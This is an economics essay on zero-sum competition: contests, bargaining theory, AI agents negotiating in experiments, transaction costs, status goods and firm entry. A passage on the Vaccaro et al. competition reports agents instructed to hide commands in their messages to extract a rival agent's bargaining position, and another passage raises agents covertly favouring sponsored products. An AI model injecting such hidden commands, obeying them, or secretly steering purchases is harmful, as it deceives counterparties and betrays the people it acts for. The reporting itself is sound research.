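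This is partly because people make mistakes, and a large budget lets them make expensive ones. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, where theory predicts spending of 22.5 each. People with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and people with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. The two studies that found no significant overspending both set tight limits on what people could spend. But overspending may not keep rising with budgets. In analyses of the same 30 experiments, revisited by Chowdhury and Marini (2024) in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, it first rises and then falls as budgets grow.

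People also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, although some may have been confused or trying to please the experimenter. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports that participants in its experiment also kept spending heavily against rivals who had spent so much that the best response, in theory, was to spend almost nothing.

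Companies may be more careful than laboratory volunteers, who are often playing with money the experimenter has just given them. In one study, people spent less when they had earned the money first. Volunteers also stay closer to the theory when they share the prize in proportion to effort than when one person wins it all.

Even in the laboratory, people do not always overspend. In tournaments where luck adds to or subtracts from each person's performance, average effort is close to what the theory predicts. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, suggest that people may hold back because luck plays such a large part, or because they can win without trying at all.

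AI agents that decide how much to spend might make fewer of these mistakes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) found no published study that compared language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In several other games, models played closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people did, but many of the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. If AI agents followed the theory in contests, the group of nine would spend 89% of the prize instead of 293%. The saving would come from better decisions about how hard to compete, not from cheaper effort.

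People can save even more by agreeing not to compete. In Sheremeta's review, pairs of contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, one person could pay the other to avoid the contest, or the two could settle it by tossing a coin. Many took the coin toss, even when one contestant was stronger or the result was not binding.

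## Negotiation and coordination

Negotiation can save what a contest would waste. Contestants who agree to toss a coin instead of fighting, for example, have negotiated a deal that leaves both better off. Two parties to a negotiation have to find an arrangement that is worth more to them together than no deal, and then divide the gain, which is a small contest in itself. Negotiating skill adds to the total only when it helps them find a better arrangement, because skill at dividing the gain just moves money from one to the other.

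Suppose a restaurant is selling a used oven that is worth $5,000 to the restaurant and $9,000 to a bakery. At any price in between, both gain, and their combined gain, called the surplus, is $4,000. If the bakery bargains the price down from $7,500 to $6,500, it is $1,000 better off and the restaurant is $1,000 worse off. But the two also have to choose a delivery date. If the oven is delivered in January instead of December, the restaurant can use it through its busy season and earn an extra $1,200, while the wait costs the bakery only $300. The later date raises the surplus to $4,900. If the restaurant takes $600 off the price in return, the bakery is $300 better off than with December delivery, and the restaurant is $600 better off.

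If both sides get better at arguing over the price, their extra skill cancels out, as in a lawsuit, but both can gain if either gets better at noticing that the date matters more to the restaurant. However, someone has to reveal what the date is worth before they can trade on it, and once the bakery knows that January is worth $1,200 to the restaurant, it can hold out for a bigger discount. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep quiet about the facts that would help them find a better deal.

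### Why worthwhile deals fail

Secrecy can also prevent a deal altogether. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They considered one seller with a single object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but only the range of possible values for the other, and the ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no voluntary bargaining procedure secures every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A procedure is voluntary if neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.

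The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers, mediation and any other procedure, because Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle. A broker can replace any procedure by taking a confidential report of each side's value and then bargaining for both exactly as they would have bargained themselves. Neither side has a reason to lie to this broker, because the broker already follows that side's best strategy. So if no broker can arrange every worthwhile sale without giving someone a reason to lie, no other procedure can either.

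A broker can get both sides to report honestly, but only by paying out more than it collects. Suppose the broker charges the bakery whatever the restaurant says the oven is worth, and pays the restaurant whatever the bakery says it is worth. Neither side then gains by lying, because its report affects only whether the sale happens, not the price it pays or receives. But with values of $5,000 and $9,000, the bakery pays $5,000, the restaurant receives $9,000, and the broker is $4,000 short. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook section, explains that this is a general problem. For both sides to report honestly, each has to receive the whole gain from trade, so together they need twice as much as the trade creates.

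The size of the loss depends on the range of possible values. In the simplest case, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let x be the buyer's value minus the seller's. Positive values of x have a probability density of 1 − x, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6

This average counts meetings without a sale as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that achieving every worthwhile sale would require an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the entire average gain. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Starting the same integral from 1/4 instead of 0 gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16% of the gain.

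A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides write down a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the oven could be worth anything from $0 to $12,000 to either side. In equilibrium, the restaurant asks for two-thirds of its own value plus $3,000, and the bakery offers two-thirds of its own value plus $1,000. If the oven is worth $5,000 to the restaurant and $9,000 to the bakery, the restaurant asks for $6,333, the bakery offers $7,000, and the oven sells for $6,667. If it is worth only $7,000 to the bakery, the bakery offers $5,667 and there is no sale, even though a sale would have gained them $2,000 in total. They can't solve this by agreeing to be honest. If the restaurant wrote down its true value, a bakery that valued the oven at $7,000 would do best to offer $4,667. It would lose some sales but pay less in the others.

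The theorem doesn't apply when a sale is certain to be worthwhile. If everyone knows that the oven is worth at most $6,000 to the restaurant and at least $8,000 to the bakery, a fixed price of $7,000 always works. The loss per trader also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Private information therefore causes the largest losses when two parties have nobody else to deal with, as when a company negotiates with its only supplier or two sides try to settle a lawsuit.

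### What better agents could change

The buyer and seller in the theorem already bargain perfectly, so AI agents can't overcome the theorem's limit just by bargaining more cleverly. They could help people who bargain less well than the theorem allows, or change the conditions under which it holds. The table shows how some of those changes would affect the sale of the oven, again with values between $0 and $12,000.

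| How the two sides trade | Restaurant's average gain | Bakery's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary procedure, private values | $844 | $844 | $1,688 |
| Both values verified, sale at the midpoint | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Restaurant learns the bakery's value | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Restaurant makes one final offer | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |

Verification would help both sides. A neutral AI agent could read the restaurant's and the bakery's accounts, work out what the oven is worth to each, announce a price and then delete what it had read. People would hesitate to show a human accountant that much. But the oven's value to the bakery depends partly on the bakery owner's plans, and an owner who knows the agent will read them can write pessimistic ones to make the oven seem less valuable.

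If only the restaurant's agent can work out the other side's value, every worthwhile sale still happens, because the restaurant charges just under what the bakery would pay. The total gain is as high as with full verification, but the bakery gets almost none of it. The bakery would therefore pay for an agent that hides the bakery's value, and the restaurant would pay for one that can still work it out. This spending could use up the extra $312.

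Commitment can help or hurt. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work showing that a procedure can be fully efficient and keep people honest without a subsidy, provided they will take part even when they know their own value and expect to lose. Two firms that trade often could sign up to such a procedure at the start of the year, before they know which deals will come up, and AI agents could carry it out. But an agent could also commit to a single final price and refuse to negotiate. The restaurant's best final price is halfway between its own value and $12,000. Committing to that price raises the restaurant's average gain by $156 and lowers the bakery's by $344. The restaurant then gains as much as it would from verification at the midpoint, so a seller that can commit in this way has no reason to open its accounts.

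Agents can also look for better terms, such as the January delivery, or for other buyers. Both increase the surplus, which makes hard bargaining over the price less likely to leave the two sides without a deal.

### How often bargains fail in practice

Larsen compared real bargaining with the theoretical limit in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020). The data covered about 265,000 negotiations in the American wholesale market for used cars, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies, banks and manufacturers. Each car first goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below the minimum, the buyer and seller bargain, with the auction price as the first offer. Larsen estimated how much buyers valued the cars using the auction, and used sellers' responses to the first offer to set limits on how much they valued them. For example, a car is worth at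 most $8,000 to a seller who accepts that offer and at least $8,000 to one who walks away.

About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The missed sales cost between 12% and 23% of the available gains. Private information explains little of this loss. Under the best possible procedure, it would have cost only $9 to $59, but the actual bargaining lost at least $223 more than that, and perhaps over $1,000 more. Better negotiators or better rules may therefore help a lot. But Larsen notes that the ideal procedure requires everyone to know how likely each possible value is, and real dealers may never get close to it.

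Consumers seem to miss worthwhile sales even more often. On eBay, sellers can invite offers below their list price, and in 2012 and 2013 each side could make up to three offers. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) analysed 12,012 negotiations over 36 products from that period. For one popular mobile phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in agreement, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of them, so at least 46% of worthwhile sales failed. For the median product, at least 37% failed. These minimums depend on assumptions, such as that buyers who offer more tend to value the product more.

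The 37% overstates the harm from failed negotiations. In the uniform case, even the best possible procedure misses 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the smallest gains. A buyer who can't agree with one seller can buy the same model from another, so some failures only delay a purchase. A failed negotiation over a company or a specialised machine does more damage.

Some bargaining skill clearly just moves money from one side to the other. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined 25.4 million eBay negotiations, of which 45% ended in agreement. Buyers with more bargaining experience paid lower prices, and experienced sellers got higher ones. People also accepted offers halfway between the two sides' positions more readily than some offers that would have given them more money. An AI agent that always pushed for as much money as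 possible might lose deals that people now reach by splitting the difference.

Backus and colleagues also found that buyers of cheap items more often paid the list price without haggling, which suggests that haggling takes about the same time and trouble whatever the item's price. AI agents could spare people most of that trouble. People might then haggle over a $10 phone case as they now do over a $500 phone. Some of the extra haggling would be useful, because a buyer who won't pay the list price may agree with the seller on a lower one. The rest would only change how the buyer and seller split the gains from a sale that would have happened anyway.

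Other evidence shows that people can learn to reach more agreements. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not phone users, attach a message to an offer. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups and found that the option cut failed negotiations by 14% among the people it led to send messages. People began writing messages immediately, but the benefit came later, apparently because regular users had to learn what to write.

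Good mediators help too. In another part of the wholesale car market, a company's employees mediate between buyers and sellers by telephone. Larsen, Lu and Zhang report in *Intermediaries in Bargaining* that high-performing mediators are 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They do this by helping the two sides agree faster, not by pressing them to continue, and in some negotiations they recover part of the lost gains. A mediator's skill doesn't cancel out as opposing negotiators' skill does, because there is no opposing mediator. If AI agents mediated as well as the best of these employees, small deals that now have no mediator could have one.

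### Experiments with AI agents on both sides

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In one of the three scenarios, a buyer and seller negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and tenant and between a recruiter and job candidate, involved several issues, so the agents could make both sides better off by trading concessions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old, so the competition compared negotiating strategies rather than models of different strength.

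Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Agents with warm instructions reached more agreements. In the scenarios with several issues, they also earned more for themselves and created more combined value, mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. When they reached a deal, they got a smaller share of it than colder agents did, and the deal was not significantly better for the two sides combined. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but those deals were worth less in total.

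The agents that were best at winning value for themselves had instructions to hide commands in their messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. This only moved money from one side to the other, and the other side's satisfaction ratings were in the bottom 4% of the competition. The best all-round agent instead prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, working out its own priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Its instructions also included protection against attempts to extract its plans, so part of its effort went into competing with the other side, even though its main strength was useful to both.

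*Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compared stronger and weaker models in a market for real belongings. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining without checking back with their owners. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model when the experiment ran in December 2025. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees actually exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

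The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they are transfers between buyer and seller. Added together, the two effects nearly cancel, so two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would.

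People with Opus also made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The extra deals could be a joint gain, since both sides of a voluntary deal normally expect to benefit. But an Opus agent that buys a bicycle may only have beaten a Haiku agent to it, which would be business stealing. A market full of strong agents did not appear to trade more. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of 196, and the all-Opus market with real exchanges produced slightly fewer than average, though one market is weak evidence. Participants were about equally satisfied with either model's deals and rated them equally fair. *Project Deal* therefore showed that a stronger agent wins a larger share, but not that it raises the joint gain.

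Surprisingly, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices in Anthropic's market once the analysis accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Instructions mattered a great deal in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, but competitors there designed and tested their instructions for days, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in interviews of under ten minutes.

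To measure the joint gain, an experimenter has to know what each item is worth to everyone, which is easier in a simulation. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market in which AI agents for consumers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the consumers and businesses are invented, researchers can calculate how much welfare the whole market creates. They can also test how easily a business can manipulate the agents. If a stronger agent gets its owner a cheaper meal from the same restaurant, total welfare stays the same, but if it finds a restaurant that suits its owner better, total welfare can rise. Researchers can therefore separate the joint gain from a larger share, but the design alone does not show that stronger agents produce both.

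### Coordination and transaction costs

Sometimes the parties agree on almost everything but don't know what to do. Suppose the bakery and a greengrocer both send half-empty vans to the same villages. Sharing one van would save them $200 a week, but someone has to notice this, compare the schedules and plan a route. They may still argue over who pays for petrol, but neither benefits if the other is bad at planning routes, so better AI on both sides should help both.

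Ronald Coase made the cost of making and enforcing agreements central to economics. In 1937, he argued that companies exist partly because using a market takes time and money. A bakery could hire whichever baker asked for the lowest wage each morning, but finding one, agreeing terms and checking the work would take up half the morning, so it employs someone instead. In 1960, Coase argued that if these transaction costs were zero, people would bargain their way to the most valuable arrangement no matter who held the legal rights at the start.

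Suppose the bakery has the right to run a noisy fan at night. Each of 20 neighbouring households would pay $300 for quiet, or $6,000 in all, and a silent fan costs $4,000. Replacing the fan would create a gain of $2,000. But if the meetings, phone calls and contract take up $150 worth of each household's time, the deal costs another $3,000 and isn't worth making. If AI agents cut that cost to $10 per household, the neighbours and the bakery can gain $1,800 between them.

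Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could cut the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts throughout the economy. Agents could also make it cheaper to find out what people want, verify who they are and enforce what they agree, which would let markets use rules that are now impractical. In slides on this work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out that many transaction costs are labour costs. Cheaper transactions could therefore add to useful output by making new deals worthwhile and by freeing people who now search, check and draft for a living to do other work. The second gain depends on people not spending the saved time on more haggling.

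Private information would still be a problem even if transactions were free. Each of the bakery's neighbours can save money by pretending not to mind the noise and letting the others pay for the new fan. With ordinary goods, having more buyers and sellers reduces the losses from secrecy, but with a benefit that everyone shares, such as quiet, having more people increases them. The outcome also still depends on who has the legal right. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) extended Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to Coase's argument. They found that when each side's gain or loss is private and follows a uniform distribution, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are. There will be too much noise if the bakery starts with the right to make it, and too little if the neighbours start with a right to quiet.

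Easy communication can also cause congestion, which Shahidi and colleagues list among the new problems that agents bring. Suppose 200 people are looking for a flat and 20 landlords each have one to let. If everyone applies for two flats, the average landlord receives 20 applications. If everyone's agent applies for all 20, each landlord receives 200, and there are still only 20 flats. The landlords' own agents can read them all, but an application no longer shows that someone particularly wants that flat. A small fee or a limit on applications would restore some of this information. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, for instance by moving part of the price into fees, and buyers' agents would then have to spend effort working out the full cost.

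An agreement between agents is also worth little unless their owners keep it. The participants in *Project Deal* were colleagues who had signed up in advance to exchange whatever their agents agreed on. Strangers would need a way to enforce their deals, and Anthropic observes that laws and policies for AI models that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist. Until courts or marketplaces decide who pays when an agent makes a bad promise, a company may want a person to approve every important contract.

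That approval takes time that agents can't reduce. If the bakery's agent finds 60 promising deals a week and the owner spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes ten hours. The owner could let the agent decide alone, but it would first need accurate information about the owner's preferences. After short interviews, Anthropic's market sold one employee a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. Some people also enjoy shopping and would rather not delegate it. Horton and colleagues acknowledge this by citing an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes.

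Someone who delegates everything to an agent has to trust the company that built it. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer whose agent saves hours of work and gets a good price, but who can't see whether it found the best offer or had a reason to favour sponsored products. To check, the customer would have to redo much of the search.

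## Positional goods and status

AI agents can help people find and negotiate for a flat with a sea view, but they can't create more seafront. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. The material economy consists of goods that producers can keep making more of with the same labour, such as bread and washing machines. The positional economy consists of things that are scarce in themselves or for social reasons, or that get worse as more people use them. *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper and García-Peñalosa, 1998) lists Hirsch's examples as works of art, access to the countryside and leadership jobs. Hirsch thought growth would frustrate people because they would compete ever harder for a fixed supply of such things.

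How much this competition wastes depends on why the good is scarce. A sea view is scarce by nature. It would be just as pleasant if everyone had one, and bidding for it uses up very little. The top job at a company is scarce because of a social limit, since a company usually has one chief executive however rich it gets. Companies don't auction the job, so candidates compete through long hours and extra qualifications, which do use up resources. A car better than the neighbours' is scarce only by comparison. Factories can build any number of good cars, but they can't make everyone's car better than average, and each attempt uses steel and labour. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) also argues that some positional competitions are worse than others.

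### Frank's arms race

The economist Robert Frank compares spending on goods like cars to an arms race. Suppose two neighbouring families can each give up some holiday to earn the money for a bigger car. The lost holiday is worth $5,000 to each family, and the extra comfort of the car is worth $2,000. Having a bigger car than the neighbours is worth another $4,000, and having a smaller one feels like losing $4,000. The table shows how much better or worse off one family is than if both had kept their old cars.

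| | Neighbours keep their old car | Neighbours buy a bigger car |
|---|---|---|
| Family keeps its old car | $0 | −$4,000 |
| Family buys a bigger car | +$1,000 | −$3,000 |

The family is $1,000 better off buying the bigger car, whatever the neighbours do. The neighbours are in the same position, so both families buy one and each ends up $3,000 worse off than if neither had.

The result changes if the families compare holidays as much as they compare cars. A family that bought the bigger car alone would gain $4,000 from having the better car and lose $4,000 from having the shorter holiday. These cancel out, leaving it $3,000 worse off, so neither family would buy. Frank's argument therefore depends on people caring more about their position in some goods than in others. He thinks they care more about their position in houses and cars than in leisure or safety at work, and so work too much.

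### Measuring positional concern

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a 1998 survey at the Harvard School of Public Health, which asked people to choose between two worlds. In one, they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. Far fewer chose less holiday time in order to have more than others. Hemenway's explanation, in Harvard Magazine, was that people judge visible things such as cars by comparison, but not things like clothespins.

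Most later surveys were also small or used convenience samples. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 and €4,000 a month while others got €6,000. The lower income that put them ahead of others was chosen by 32.8%, while 25.3% chose to be ahead on leisure and 16.4% on debt. Their children's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

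A simple formula shows how much people must care about others' incomes to give these answers. Suppose satisfaction depends on a person's own income divided by others' income raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 0, others' incomes don't matter, and if *a* is 1, only relative income does. Choosing to be ahead implies an *a* above 1/3 in the Harvard question and above about 0.26 in the German one. If everyone's *a* were 1/3, doubling all incomes would please each person as much as a 59% raise that nobody else got. Brekke and Howarth, in *Status, Growth and the Environment*, similarly attribute at least a third of prosperity's effect on well-being to status. By these estimates, growth does less good than it seems to, but it still does a lot.

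One criticism is that the choices are hypothetical and have no consequences for the people making them. Behringer and colleagues checked whether the answers reflected real habits of comparison. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage on everything except debt, although for leisure the link disappeared after controlling for other attitudes. The answers also had other causes. People who believed in hard work more often chose the world with less leisure, perhaps because they like working, and people dissatisfied with their income may have chosen the higher income because they needed it. Correcting for both effects would widen the gap between income and leisure, which would support Frank.

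Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that a is close to 1 and that raising everyone's income would barely increase happiness. But one year's income is a poor guide to what a household can afford, so the method probably understates the benefit of being richer.

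Experiments avoid the problem that people choose where they live. David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing their coworkers' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, while those paid more became no happier. In the Netherlands, a lottery gives cash and a BMW to ticket holders in randomly chosen postcodes. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people who lived next door to winners but had no ticket spent more on cars.

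The lottery result is the best evidence of an arms race, because it shows people changing what they buy. Unhappiness about a richer neighbour doesn't by itself imply wasteful spending. *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status* models people as comparing how well off they are overall, rather than what they own. If the comparisons are not too intense, they make people unhappy without changing what they buy, so taxing big cars wouldn't help.

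### Can growth stop making people better off?

Cooper, Garcia-Penalosa and Funk (2001) published a model of status competition, which is set out in detail in the 1998 working paper. People in the model buy normal goods, which they enjoy for themselves, and status goods, which only affect how they rank against their friends. When someone buys more of the status good than a friend, the friend loses as much satisfaction as the buyer gains. Companies can do research to improve normal goods or to make status goods more prestigious, for instance through a new version or an advertising campaign.

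Let σ be the prestige of the status good and N the number of people in a group of friends. Winning a comparison adds ln σ to a person's satisfaction, and losing one subtracts it. In equilibrium, each person's average satisfaction is

ln(quantity of normal goods the whole budget could buy × their quality) − (N − 1) ln σ

People are therefore no better off than if they had spent everything on normal goods and lost every comparison. If they expected to do worse than that, they would stop competing. The table shows the result for two friends with equal incomes.

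| Prestige (σ) | Share of budget spent on status goods | As good as having this share of the income and no status goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 25% |

For two friends, doubling prestige cancels the benefit of doubling the quality of normal goods. Prestige does more damage in a larger group because each person has more rivals. Welfare stagnates if the growth rate of prestige, multiplied by the number of rivals each person has, equals the growth rate of normal goods' quality. If AI sped up both kinds of progress equally, welfare would rise or fall faster, but in the same direction as before.

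In the model, welfare eventually falls because research follows spending. More prestige shifts spending towards status goods, which makes the next status innovation more profitable, until all the researchers work on status goods. The model assumes that improving normal goods never shifts spending back to them. Cooper and García-Peñalosa acknowledge that if it did, long-run welfare could rise, stay flat or fall, though its growth would still be slower than possible.

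Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model a society where people care about their rank in visible spending. When incomes rise, almost everyone spends more on status, and people at any given income are worse off. Someone who still earns $50,000 after the neighbours get raises has dropped in rank, but the neighbours may have gained, so the result doesn't mean that growth hurts everyone. In a later paper, *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, they compare people who keep the same rank. Raising the lowest incomes helps the poorest but can hurt people in the middle, even if middle incomes rise too, because people in the middle have to spend more to stay ahead of those below them.

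Models based on rank have trouble explaining why the very rich would affect everyone else. If a billionaire's wealth doubles, nobody's rank changes. *Cardinal Sins?* cites considerable evidence that richer neighbours make people worse off, but finds that existing theories are inconsistent with most of the ways top incomes might have this effect.

### Land and rents

Better technology can make most goods cheaper, but part of what people pay for housing is the location. Suppose a town has 200 households and 200 identical flats, 100 near the station and 100 on the outskirts, and every household would pay an extra 10% of its income to live near the station. If AI doubles everyone's income, landlords near the station can charge twice as much extra rent, and still only 100 households live there. If robots halve the cost of building, the extra rent for the location remains.

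In this example, people spend the same share of their income on location as before. The share rises only if they want to spend a growing part of their income on it, as Turner expects. Competition for good locations may explain part of the rise in British rents from 6% to 12% of GDP after 1985, but Britain also built millions of homes in that time, and the figure includes rent for the buildings as well as the land. Planning rules also make homes near stations scarcer than the limited supply of land alone would, and a council could allow taller buildings there.

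The whole 12% also shouldn't be counted as zero-sum work, because competing for homes occupies few people apart from estate agents, planning lawyers and the like. Rising rents could still leave tenants with little of the gain from AI.

AI might make location less important, though it would not make natural beaches less scarce. Self-driving cars would make a long commute easier, and remote work can remove it. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a house is valuable mainly because its land is close to other people, and that this closeness would matter less for production if machines did most of it. Imas added that a tax on land would therefore raise too little to pay for large redistribution programmes.

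### Imas and Trammell on what stays scarce

Imas and Trammell disagree about what people will spend their money on once machines can make nearly everything. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards the "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what the customer wants, as in nursing, teaching, hospitality and craft. This is partly because people like to have what others can't. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In another experiment, human-made art prints gained 44% in value when there was only one copy, compared with 21% for AI-made prints.

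Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, starts with an example that favours Imas. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and let satisfaction be

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

In this model, machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as humans, but people eventually have enough of what machines make. With labor (L) fixed at 1 and capital (K) at 5, people spend about 52% of their money on human services. If K doubles to 10, that share rises to 99%, because another machine-made good is then worth almost nothing to them.

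Trammell doubts this will happen, because inventors keep creating new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people later bought cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. The original Coca-Cola is still unique, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as companies introduced other drinks. Trammell also lists goods other than human services that could stay scarce, such as beaches, historical artefacts and military power. He expects labour's share of income to approach zero in the long run.

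Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector includes care and education and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. He also accepts that labour's overall share may shrink, and that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income. In the interview, he said economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle such questions.

Even if Imas is right, most relational work isn't zero-sum. A patient who values a nurse's company doesn't need other patients to go without it. The positional part is the extra that people pay for exclusivity. For the human-made print, that is at most about 31% of the price (44/144), and some of that may come from feeling a connection with the artist rather than from exclusivity.

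### Ways out of the status race

People can also seek status in many separate hierarchies. Willemyns's *At least you're likable*, a response to Imas, contrasts a single master ranking with a world in which every field has its own stars. A town with a choir, a chess club and a football team can have three people at the top instead of one. Cooper and García-Peñalosa's formula suggests that competing in smaller groups does much less harm. If σ is 1.1, competing in a group of 11 is as bad as losing 61% of one's income, compared with 17% in a group of three. But in Dennis Snower's model of technology and status, people who retreat into narrower groups help one another less and compete with other groups more. In the model, once status goods make up a large enough share of production, further technological progress makes people worse off.

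New products offer another way out of competition for status, since a drug that cures migraines is just as useful when everyone has it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as examples of things earlier generations never imagined wanting. But cosmetic surgery is at least partly positional, and Cooper and García-Peñalosa point out that companies have turned work clothes, sports shoes and two-way radios into status symbols. AI can speed up research into both positional and non-positional products, so the benefit depends on which kind people pay for.

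Status can also reward useful work. A donor may pay for a hospital wing to outdo a rival, and patients benefit whichever donor wins. Trammell suggests that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos founded their rocket companies partly for status, and expects the richest people to compete increasingly over who owns the most productive assets. That would build more factories and data centres than competing over yachts, but the extra capacity would add to useful output only if someone eventually used what it produced.

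## Entry and research: rivalry between firms

A new bakery can sell more than a thousand loaves a day and barely change how much bread a town eats, because most of its customers used to buy bread elsewhere. The owner treats the sales taken from rivals as income like any other. This business stealing can make a bakery profitable to open even when the town would be better off without it.

In Mankiw and Whinston's model (*Free entry and social inefficiency*, 1986), firms pay a fixed cost to enter a market and keep entering until one more would lose money. If all firms sell the same product, more tend to enter than is best for society, provided that the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit and each existing firm sells less when a new one arrives.

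The table applies their simplest example to a town where a bakery costs $1,000 a day to keep open and a loaf costs $2 to make. Nobody buys bread at $10 a loaf, and each dollar off the price sells another 1,000 loaves a day.

| Bakeries | Price of a loaf | Loaves sold per day | Daily profit per bakery | Daily gain to customers and owners together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.00 | 6,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 |
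| 4 | $3.60 | 6,400 | $1,560 | $26,720 |
| 7 | $3.00 | 7,000 | $0 | $24,500 |

The fourth bakery sells 1,600 loaves, but the first three sell 1,200 fewer between them. The 400 extra loaves are worth $720 more to customers than they cost to make, which doesn't cover the $1,000 fixed cost. The owner still earns $1,560 a day. Seven bakeries open, although three would be best for the town as a whole.

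With seven bakeries instead of three, the lower price makes customers $6,500 a day better off, while the owners lose $9,000. Capping the number of bakeries would therefore raise the combined total for customers and owners, but at the customers' expense.

But too few firms may enter when newcomers add variety. Suppose the fourth bakery sells rye bread, which nobody else in town makes. A customer who would pay $6 for a rye loaf and gets it for $4 gains $2 that the bakery never collects, so the owner's profit leaves out part of the benefit of opening. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can outweigh business stealing, so that too few firms enter, but whether it does depends on customers' tastes and how firms compete. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms that too few firms also enter when newcomers bring their rivals business.

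### When AI makes entry cheaper

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of new firms rose sharply in the parts of China with the most AI skills after ChatGPT was released in 2022. If AI cut the fixed cost of a bakery from $1,000 to about $88 a day, 26 bakeries would open where eight would be best. But the waste would fall from 7.8% to 3.8% of the bread market's maximum value, because each unnecessary bakery would cost far less.

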